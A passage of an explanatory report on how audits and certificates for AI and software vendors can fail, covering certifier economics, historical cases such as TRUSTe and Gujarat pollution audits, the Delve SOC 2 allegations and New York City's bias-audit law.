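| SOC 2 | Controls over security and data | Not required | Usually yearly | Accounting firms |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards on a chosen agent | Yes, AIUC does | Tests every three months, audit every year | AIUC, which also sells insurance, and its audit firms |

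The combination makes sense for buyers, who could learn from one exercise whether a vendor protects their data and whether its agent resists attack. All the testing of the AI comes from the AIUC-1 half, so how often the AI is tested should depend on whether the partners keep AIUC-1's three-month rule. "Independent" needs qualification because, although the accounting firms are independent of the vendor in the usual sense, the vendor pays them, and AIUC has the same interests here as in its own scheme. The AICPA's members also gain a new service to sell to the software companies that already buy SOC 2 reports from them.

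### The case for certifying processes

AIUC-1 tests the AI itself, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only a company's processes. The best reason to value a process certificate is that a test result applies only to the version tested, whereas a company with a sound process will test the next version too and know who has to act if it fails. Aguardic, otherwise fairly sceptical, makes this argument for ISO/IEC 42001, saying that regulated buyers want to know whether a vendor can stay safe as it adds new models, data sources and users.

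A process standard can also cover very different products. It would be hard to write one test for software that ranks complaints, a tool that reads X-rays and an agent that books flights, but the companies that make them can all keep a list of their AI systems and investigate incidents. A vendor that has to show auditors a year of incident tickets and approval records will probably find it easier to do some of the work than to keep faking the records. This argument for certification rests on reasoning and on the mixed results for older ISO standards. KPMG lists "improved quality and reliability of AI systems" among the benefits of certification but offers no measurements.

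Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, accept much of this. They compared ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and a Swiss consumer label, and rated each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance, coverage of the AI life cycle and credibility. They call the standard, the NIST framework and the Act together a usable baseline for any future certificate.

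ISO/IEC 42001 scored "none" on impact, and no instrument scored higher than "partial". Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that "outcome assurance is absent" from existing schemes, by which they mean evidence of benefit. A company could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, pass the Act's assessment and follow the NIST framework, and still sell a product that does nobody any measurable good. They want a new, independent certificate with several levels, the higher ones requiring increasingly strong evidence that a system helps the people it affects.

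The ratings are the researchers' judgements from published documents, and some are open to dispute. They rate ISO/IEC 42001 "none" for market signalling, although vendors advertise the certificate to win sales. That rating is easier to defend if a signal must let buyers compare certified products. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, is also arguing for a new kind of certificate. The ten instruments don't include AIUC-1, the obvious comparison for a scheme based on results.

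AIUC-1 would probably not have changed the main conclusion. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs, such as its answers in a test, from its outcomes, its effects on people once it is in use. AIUC's tests measure outputs, so a buyer can learn from them that an agent resisted 900 attempts to make it misbehave, but not whether its users are better off.

A system can also help most people and still harm some, and a buyer worried about safety needs to know about the harm first. The complaint software could pass a test of benefit because most customers with serious complaints now get a reply sooner, even though those who write clumsy English wait longer than they did before the bank bought it. An average would hide this harm. None of these certificates requires the bank to compare how long each group waited before and after the software arrived, though it could do so from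 its own records.

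## How markets for audits and certificates fail

The bank has no such records until it has bought the software. While choosing between vendors, it has to guess which of them are careful, and each vendor knows far more about its own product than the bank does. Used-car buyers face the same problem, an example King and colleagues took from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses the American slang for bad used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, judged the article probably the most important contribution to the economics of information.

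### Why careful sellers leave

Suppose half of all vendors test their software carefully. A careful product is worth $100,000 to the bank and costs the vendor $80,000 to supply. A careless one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If the bank could tell them apart, it could buy either kind at a price that left both sides better off. Since it can't, the most it will pay for any product is the average value,

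0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $40,000 = $70,000

Careful vendors would lose $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop testing. The bank soon realises that only careless products remain and lowers its offer to $40,000. The trade in careful products has ended without anyone lying, even though each sale would have left the bank and the vendor a combined $20,000 better off.

Real markets rarely collapse this completely, because buyers learn something from trials and from other customers. But a short trial is least likely to reveal rare or hidden faults, such as the poor ranking of badly written complaints, and those are the faults a careful vendor spends money to prevent.

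Akerlof discussed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Certificates do a similar job. If a certifier can identify the careful vendors and the bank believes the certifier, those vendors can charge up to $100,000 again, and each would pay several thousand dollars for the certificate. However, the certifier is also selling something, and the bank may be no better at judging audits than at judging software.

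### What a certifier gains by revealing little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models markets in which a profit-maximizing certifier has no competitors and chooses what to disclose. In these markets, the certifier reveals only whether a product meets some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

For example, suppose five vendors sell products worth $0, $25,000, $50,000, $75,000 and $100,000, and buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. If the certifier publishes exact values, no vendor will pay more than its product is worth. The certifier can therefore earn at most $150,000, for instance by charging each of the top three vendors $50,000.

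Now suppose the certifier gives all five products the same certificate. Buyers will pay the average value, $50,000, for any certified product, so each vendor will pay almost that much to be certified, and the certifier earns nearly $250,000. The vendor of the best product would like to refuse, but buyers would then assume its product was worthless. The certifier's minimal standard would exclude a sixth product that did $60,000 of damage to its buyer, because including it would pull down the average.

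In this example, the products' quality doesn't depend on the certifier. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that when sellers can choose their products' quality, a certifier leads them to improve it, though not as much as they would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

Many real certifiers reveal only a pass. The paper *Coarse Grades* compares two American labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy cost. Revealing only a pass fits Lizzeri's model, but a certifier can have innocent reasons for doing so. Shoppers easily understand a simple pass, and middling companies may be more willing to apply if nobody will see their scores.

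Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, in a model where buyers work out what each certificate implies about the product. If buyers, such as a bank choosing among several AI schemes, only notice that there is a seal, certifiers have no reason to compete on information, so they compete for the companies that pay them.

### A seal that attracts worse sellers

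Careless companies will also apply for a seal if it is easy enough to get, and they may be the most eager applicants.

Suppose there are 1,000 vendors, 100 of them untrustworthy, and any of them can get a seal by paying $5,000 and filling in a form. Most of the 900 trustworthy vendors already have a good name and would gain less than $5,000 in sales, so only 90 apply. The untrustworthy ones gain more from looking respectable, and 40 apply. The share of untrustworthy vendors is then

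with the seal: 40 / 130 = 31%

without the seal: 60 / 870 = 7%

A buyer who knew nothing else about a vendor should trust it less if it had the seal. Economists call this adverse selection. In general, a seal is good news only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

which means that a trustworthy seller must be more likely to hold the seal than an untrustworthy one. In the example the figures are 10% and 40%.

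Benjamin Edelman (2009), an economist (not the sociologist Lauren Edelman), found a real case of adverse selection in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals, which websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites and compared those that held the seal with those that didn't. His data on the sites' behavior came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically, gave a fresh email address to each form it found, and counted the messages that followed. The software also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

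Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. One seal holder, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy policies, so a site could send its users a great deal of email without breaking the rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an early version of his study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first.

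Both sides could be right. If bad sites were especially likely to apply, TRUSTe could have rejected some, improved the rest and still had members that were worse than average. But a visitor deciding whether to enter an email address needs to know how the site behaves now, not how much it has improved.

TRUSTe had little financial reason to be stricter. As Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for a rejection. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from users after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

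People kept trusting TRUSTe's seal, perhaps because its early members had deserved that trust. Respectable companies had founded TRUSTe, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its logo, so later, less trustworthy members could benefit from its reputation until users noticed the difference. By Edelman's measure, 1.7% of the sites on TRUSTe's list in August 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those listed in January 2006. He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend depends on his assumption that sites don't change much.

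A stricter rival did worse commercially. BBBOnLine was run by the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles consumer complaints. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed SiteAdvisor's tests. With so few failures, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate had the opposite sign. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and eventually closed the programme to new ones, apparently because so few sites had joined. The backlog may partly explain why it did worse, but a thorough evaluation takes time, and applicants who can get a seal faster elsewhere may not wait.

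### Shopping for a lenient inspector

A company can also look for an easy pass within a single scheme. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the private garages that New York State licenses to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers with a discount, but it can attract them by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

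Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After allowing for a car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, they found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing there by just under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each extra competitor, a garage passed roughly one more in every 100 cars that should have failed.

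Cars in busy neighbourhoods might differ in ways the records don't capture, so the researchers looked for further evidence of cheating. Some garages, such as a police department's, test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other garages were nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often, did not rise with competition either.

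The researchers also compared older and newer cars, because the rules make it easier to cheat with older ones. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before the test, but some of the computer's indicators then stay unset until somebody has driven the car for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 can pass with up to two unset indicators, and newer cars with at most one. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a pattern that honest differences between neighbourhoods would be unlikely to produce.

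New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, although new garages with no rival nearby were stricter than average. All certifiers of AI management systems are new to that market, but many have an older business to protect. They can also compete on price, which the garages could not, and a lower price may just mean a shorter audit.

### Buying a report instead of an audit

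In the Indian state of Gujarat, some auditors of industrial pollution probably skipped the measurements they were hired to take. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested reforms to this system in an experiment with the Board. They left half of the plants under the old rules, and those plants show how the market worked without the reforms.

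Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors could hardly charge so little without skipping some of the sampling or laboratory work. Plants wanted the document but had no use for the information in it. The Board could cut off the water and electricity of a plant that failed to submit a report, but it considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

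A bank's purchasing department can also create demand for lenient certificates. If its staff need a certificate to close a file and can use a lenient one as easily as a strict one, the vendor has no reason to pay for the strict one.

Teams from engineering colleges revisited plants and took the same readings at the same places to check the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The college teams found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors probably thought an invented figure just under the limit was safer than a very low one, but so many similar figures were suspicious in themselves. The near-identical audit reports described in the allegations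 against the compliance company Delve are suspicious for the same reason.

Gujarat already had rules to prevent this. Auditors needed technical qualifications, the Board recertified them every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed a false report could lose its licence. These rules did not stop auditors from filing false reports while the plants chose and paid them. AI certifiers now face broadly similar rules on competence and accreditation.

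### What happened when the auditors' incentives changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once for a randomly chosen half. They randomly assigned each plant an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. The college teams rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

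False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. But auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, when the true share was 14%.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor. If the Board had never punished anyone,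 honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300.

Because the trial introduced the changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, auditors could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and if rechecks were the only change, lenient auditors would still attract more customers. An AI scheme that copied only the random assignment, or only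 the central fund, would not necessarily achieve an 80% improvement. Even the full package might become less effective after two years if rechecking teams started to collude with auditors.

### Why an AI audit is harder to recheck

An AI accreditor could copy most of this now by collecting a standard fee from each vendor, choosing the certifier by lot and paying the certifier directly, but the recheck would be harder to copy.

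In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same outlet ten days later and expect a similar reading. A second team of ISO/IEC 42001 auditors could reread a vendor's records and interview the same staff, and might well catch an auditor who had never opened the files. But the second team would have no physical measurement to compare, and two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough.

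Tests of the AI itself are easier to repeat, but the vendor may have replaced the model since the audit. Even the same model can answer the same question differently, since modern AI models are probabilistic, as Tomei and colleagues note. Suppose an auditor reports that an agent misbehaves in 2% of tests, and a rechecking team then finds eight failures in 200 tests of the same kind, or 4%. If the auditor's figure was correct, the team would still find eight or more failures about 5% of the time, so this result alone wouldn't justify an accusation. An accreditor would need to combine many rechecks of the same auditor, much as the Gujarat researchers averaged over many readings.

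Vendors could make rechecks easier by keeping a copy of the version the auditor tested. The second team should write new questions, since a vendor can tune its software to pass the old ones. It should also use an ordinary customer's account, in case the vendor gives auditors a more carefully controlled version. For the complaint software, the bank would have to share fresh complaints from its queue, and somebody would have to decide which were serious, a kind of judgement that measuring particulates in Gujarat did not require.

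### When a good name is worth protecting

Certifiers can reply that they would be foolish to sell easy passes, because few companies will pay for a certificate that buyers don't respect. A certifier with 500 clients, each worth $20,000 a year in profit, would lose $1 million a year if the exposure of a sham audit drove away a tenth of them. Going easy on one client to keep its $20,000 therefore loses money on average once the chance of exposure passes 2%. A newcomer with ten clients would lose only one, worth $20,000, so it has far less reason to be careful.

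*Opacity and honest certification* (2013), a theoretical paper, finds that under certain conditions a certifier tempted by bribes can stay credible by making honest certification more attractive to high-quality producers.

Honest auditors survived even in Gujarat's old market. In a companion article, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues compared the 17 audit firms whose accuracy they could measure there. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, some only slightly and the worst by 1.5 standard deviations. The more accurate firms appeared to earn more, and their clients received about a fifth fewer costly penalties than other firms' clients. The Board's head told the researchers that the Board knew which auditors were good, so a fairly clean plant could hire a strict auditor to show that the plant had little to hide. With only 17 firms, the difference in pay could easily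 be chance, and plants that chose strict auditors may have been better run in other ways.

In the same market, a good reputation achieved little on its own. A few accurate auditors found clients who wanted accuracy, but dirtier plants kept hiring lenient auditors, and most reports the Board received were still unreliable. In their paper on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation gives auditors a better incentive where a few large firms dominate the market, but that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reports reliable without oversight.

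Reputation also depends on someone tracing a failure back to the certifier. A person who got spam after trusting a TRUSTe seal might not know which website had passed on the address, and so would have no reason to blame the seal. If a newspaper discovers that the complaint software ignores people who write clumsy English, it will name the bank and perhaps the vendor, but probably not the firm that certified the vendor two years earlier. Edelman suggested that regulators could publish users' complaints about certified websites. An AI accreditor could go further and publish how often each certifier's approved products failed a recheck. The bank could then ask its vendor why it had chosen the certifier with the highest failure rate.

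## The Delve case and near-identical audit reports

Outsiders can seldom compare one auditor's SOC 2 reports, because these are shared confidentially with customers and others who have a reason to read them. In December 2025, a few hundred customers of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software, received an anonymous email about a company spreadsheet. The spreadsheet, which anyone could open, linked to hundreds of draft audit reports. Some of the customers pooled what they knew, and in March 2026 one of them published an analysis under a pseudonym.

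In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company Delve of writing auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and of using audit firms that signed whatever they received. Delve denies this. No court, regulator or accounting board is known to have ruled on the dispute.

According to the email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged the leak to customers and said human error had exposed an "internal audit automation document" with links to draft reports. DeepDelver also posted copies of the drafts, so others can check the counts.

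DeepDelver is hardly a neutral source. The author's company was a Delve customer that passed its audit with evidence it knew to be false, kept quiet, and then lost deals when buyers asked questions. This gives the author a motive for anger, but the author also admits to things most people would rather hide.

### Who writes each part of a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report usually has five sections. Some of the text can reasonably match another company's report, and some of it can't.

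| Section | Who writes it | Could it match another company's? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor's opinion | The auditor | Largely, since the form is standard |
| 2. Management's assertion that the report is accurate | The company, often from the auditor's template | Largely |
| 3. Description of the system | The company | In places, but different systems need different descriptions |
| 4. Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the auditor writes the tests and results | The controls may match, but the results should vary |
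| 5. Other information | The company | Rarely |

Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts and that state law requires a licensed accountant to perform the examination.

The auditor has to be independent because of Section 4. Suppose the vendor of the complaint software writes in Section 3 that it backs up its data every day. The bank can't see the backups, so it relies on the auditor to check them and record the result in Section 4. If the vendor's compliance software writes that result too, Section 4 only repeats the vendor's claim, which nobody has checked.

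Business ties can also compromise an auditor who does examine the evidence. KPMG (2026) names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats when an audit firm has a business relationship with a software provider. A firm that gets most of its clients through one provider has an obvious reason not to fail those clients. The AICPA published guidance on such arrangements in April 2026. Its core message, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), is that the auditor's scope, timing, evidence-gathering and conclusions must not depend on a commercial relationship.

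### What the leaked drafts contained

DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, the ISO standard for information security. The same vague sentence appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports: "The infrastructure comprises cloud architecture including database, networking devices, virtual servers, etc." Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Both describe the company's system, so customers most likely accepted a template. That is careless, but it doesn't show that anyone faked an audit.

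The test results are much harder to explain. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor's tests and conclusions were identical, and the same four controls "could not be tested". For three of them, the stated reasons were that the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. The fourth was cybersecurity insurance, which an auditor can test by asking for the policy, but the drafts said it could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents.

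An honest auditor does sometimes write that a control could not be tested. If no customer left during the period, there is no deletion of a former customer's data to examine. But suppose each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for the three months that the reports typically covered. The chance that all 259 did so is

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

or about one in 600,000. The files include test entries and some duplicates, so they represent fewer than 259 companies, but even for 100 companies the chance would be only 0.6%.

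Other details suggest that the results came from a template. Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's favourable opinion before customers had filled in the parts highlighted for them (a signature, a short description of the company and two diagrams). Somebody had typed "g" as the company's name in one test entry, and the resulting draft included an auditor's report. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

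The evidence given to auditors could be ready-made too. Delve's platform supplied default minutes for a board meeting in which the directors reviewed the budget, discussed the annual risk assessment and considered fundraising. The customer had to add names, dates and any action items. Default minutes are harmless if a board meets and somebody edits the text to record what happened. DeepDelver's company had never held a real board meeting but adopted the minutes anyway. Its report stated that the auditor had inspected evidence of regular board meetings and found no exceptions.

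DeepDelver estimates that becoming "compliant" this way took the company about four hours, plus two hours for each employee. Doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

### The template defence

Delve published a reply on 20 March. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company argued that reports naturally overlap because most modern compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finalising their own materials. Delve also says it only connects customers with independent auditors. In a statement quoted in Infinity Compliance's timeline, it said, "We have never signed an audit report," and compared itself to tax preparation software.

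In a video on 3 April, the founders went further and called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with "cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

The template argument is reasonable for controls, since fifty small software companies that rent servers from the same provider may well need the same fifty. But it doesn't explain why fifty audits of those controls would all have the same results. The comparison with tax software has a similar weakness, because tax software prepares the customer's return but doesn't write the tax inspector's findings. Delve could be telling the truth when it says it never signed a report, but it is accused of writing what the auditors signed.

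DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for a client called Ziina and found that the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet, but shows only a few examples. If the drafts were only starting points, the final reports should have changed more. One client had replaced the standard system description with a long, detailed one of its own, but its report still had the same tests and results as the rest.

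There is strong evidence that the results were written in advance, at least in the drafts DeepDelver analysed. An auditor could examine a company's evidence and agree with every word of a draft, but it is hard to believe that this happened hundreds of times without anybody correcting the entry on insurance. There is less evidence about what the audit firms did before signing, since their working papers are not public, and the files contain little evidence of what anyone at Delve intended.

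### What happened next

Delve kept denying the accusations but changed how it worked. Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during a period of rapid growth, said the company had "pushed hard on automation", and announced a new network of auditors and free re-audits for all customers. *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a summary of the company's statement, adds that Delve halted all automation that interacted with audits. These changes suggest that the automation was more involved in the audits than tax software is in a tax inspection, but they are not an admission that earlier reports were false.

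Y Combinator, the start-up investor and training programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it in early April. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed this publicly, according to Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*. The split is weak evidence about the audits, because Delve was also accused of selling another start-up's open-source software as its own. Delve says the licence allowed commercial use. In the part of a leaked message quoted in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), Y Combinator's chief executive wrote of broken trust between founders and did not mention audits. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve in 2025, took down a blog post about the investment and then restored it, according to Particle.news' *Y Combinator Drops Delve After Allegations Over Open-Source Code and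 Compliance Claims*.

The lawsuits that people connect with the case may not settle it either. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), a blog post from a compliance software company, blames Delve's audits for a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies. The class action it describes, Gill v. Mercor.io Corporation, began in a federal court in California on 1 April 2026 and accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic cybersecurity. A court could decide that claim without considering who wrote an audit report. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026), an article about another compliance start-up, still described the claims against Delve as allegations.

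The AICPA responded more broadly in May 2026, with an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that if a firm's SOC 2 engagements ignore each client's particular risks and produce identical reports, sample sizes and tests, reviewers should treat them as "nonconforming", meaning they fall short of professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on 1 June. As the article describes it, the alert concerns the whole market and does not accuse Delve or its auditors of anything.

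### Who could have noticed earlier

Some accountants had noticed the general pattern before DeepDelver's post. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said of some unnamed firms, in the February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, that "any five of their reports" would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, but anyone who has five of their reports can easily check the claim.

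Peer reviewers could have tested it. A reviewer who opens one file sees a complete report with a result for every control and has nothing to compare it with. The AICPA now warns that one file is often not enough, and suggests that reviewers who see signs of trouble compare several, often about five. Suppose 40% of a firm's reports come from a template. The chance that five reports picked at random include at least two of them is

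1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 66%

so five files would usually expose the template and one never could. Peer review only helps if the firm takes part, though, and Pawlicki warns that some people who sign these reports are not enrolled in it or have no licence at all.

Companies buying from Delve's customers may not have realised how well placed they were to spot problems. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never looked at the SOC 2 report. Others asked for the latest risk assessment or the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. DeepDelver's company had never had a penetration test, and some of its deals stalled when buyers asked for the results, which exposed a gap the audit should have caught.

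A bank with 200 software vendors has a large collection of SOC 2 reports, which most outsiders lack. Its staff could compare the test results in three reports from the same auditor, skipping the opinion letters and the lists of controls. In Delve's case, even one report might have been enough. According to DeepDelver, Delve's usual auditor claimed in every Type II report to cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but Section 4 contained tests for security only.

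Some of the evidence was on the public "trust pages" that Delve hosted, where customers displayed their security measures. DeepDelver examined 322 pages that covered only SOC 2 and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. Delve's argument about standard controls could explain that similarity, but not why, in DeepDelver's experience, the page was full of completed controls before the company had done any work.

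Comparing the text of audit reports can miss copied material. Delve's customer Lovable used a different audit firm, whose tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, but DeepDelver says the evidence still included the same ready-made board minutes. Comparing the auditors' results would not have revealed this. A dishonest provider could also ask a language model to reword every report, which would remove the odd sentence that gave away 493 drafts but would not change whether a penetration test took place.

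### Whether AI governance certificates were involved

All 575 leaked files were for SOC 2 or ISO 27001, so none concerned an AI governance certificate. But Delve also sold help with AI standards. *Get compliant in days, not months* lists ISO/IEC 42001 among Delve's frameworks, and the company's AWS marketplace entry adds the NIST framework. On its ISO 42001 page, Delve promises 10 to 15 hours of preparation, one or two weeks to set up the platform, and an audit of one to three weeks. The audit time is not suspicious, because Schellman gives the same range for the main stage of its own audits. DeepDelver says that Delve's platform didn't support ISO 42001 and that outside consultants did the work by hand.

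The case is therefore no evidence that anyone has faked an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and we can't infer from it how common fake audits are, even for SOC 2. Pawlicki believes most service organisations hire credible auditors, but she gives no figures.

The discovery in the Delve case depended heavily on the length of the documents. A SOC 2 report describes each test and its result, so a template leaves traces that a reader can find. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate describes no tests, and even honest certificates from one certifier look almost identical. If a certifier approved two complaint-software vendors without examining either, the bank could compare their certificates and see nothing wrong. It would need the audit reports, or at least the two Statements of Applicability, to make the kind of comparison that DeepDelver made.

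## What happens when the law relies on audits and frameworks

New York City makes audits of hiring software easier to compare by requiring employers to publish the results. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

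No other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. The city relied mainly on publicity, on the theory that job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools and employers would then buy fairer ones.

### The impact ratio

The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

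If a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. Under this law, an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

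Some tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

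### Employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two banks could therefore use the same software to score the same kind of applicant and have different duties. The law would apply to a bank that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not to one that gives the score 30% and the interview and test 35% each. An inspector would have to find out how recruiters make decisions in practice, which may not match the written weights.

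Some people predicted this before the city finalized the rules. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the final draft. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the requirement that a tool "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the requirement, and the city kept it.

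For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had published a report.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of these employers with no visible report broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notice by email, posted its report somewhere the students missed, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. Some of these would be violations and some wouldn't, and an outsider can't tell which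 has happened, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that company's behaviour, though nobody knows whether applicants did better with its human recruiters.

The sample leans towards professional jobs because most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The search also took place only four months after the law took effect. A later search of a wider range of employers might have found a higher or lower rate, but a missing report would have been just as hard to interpret.

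### Why an employer might hide its audit

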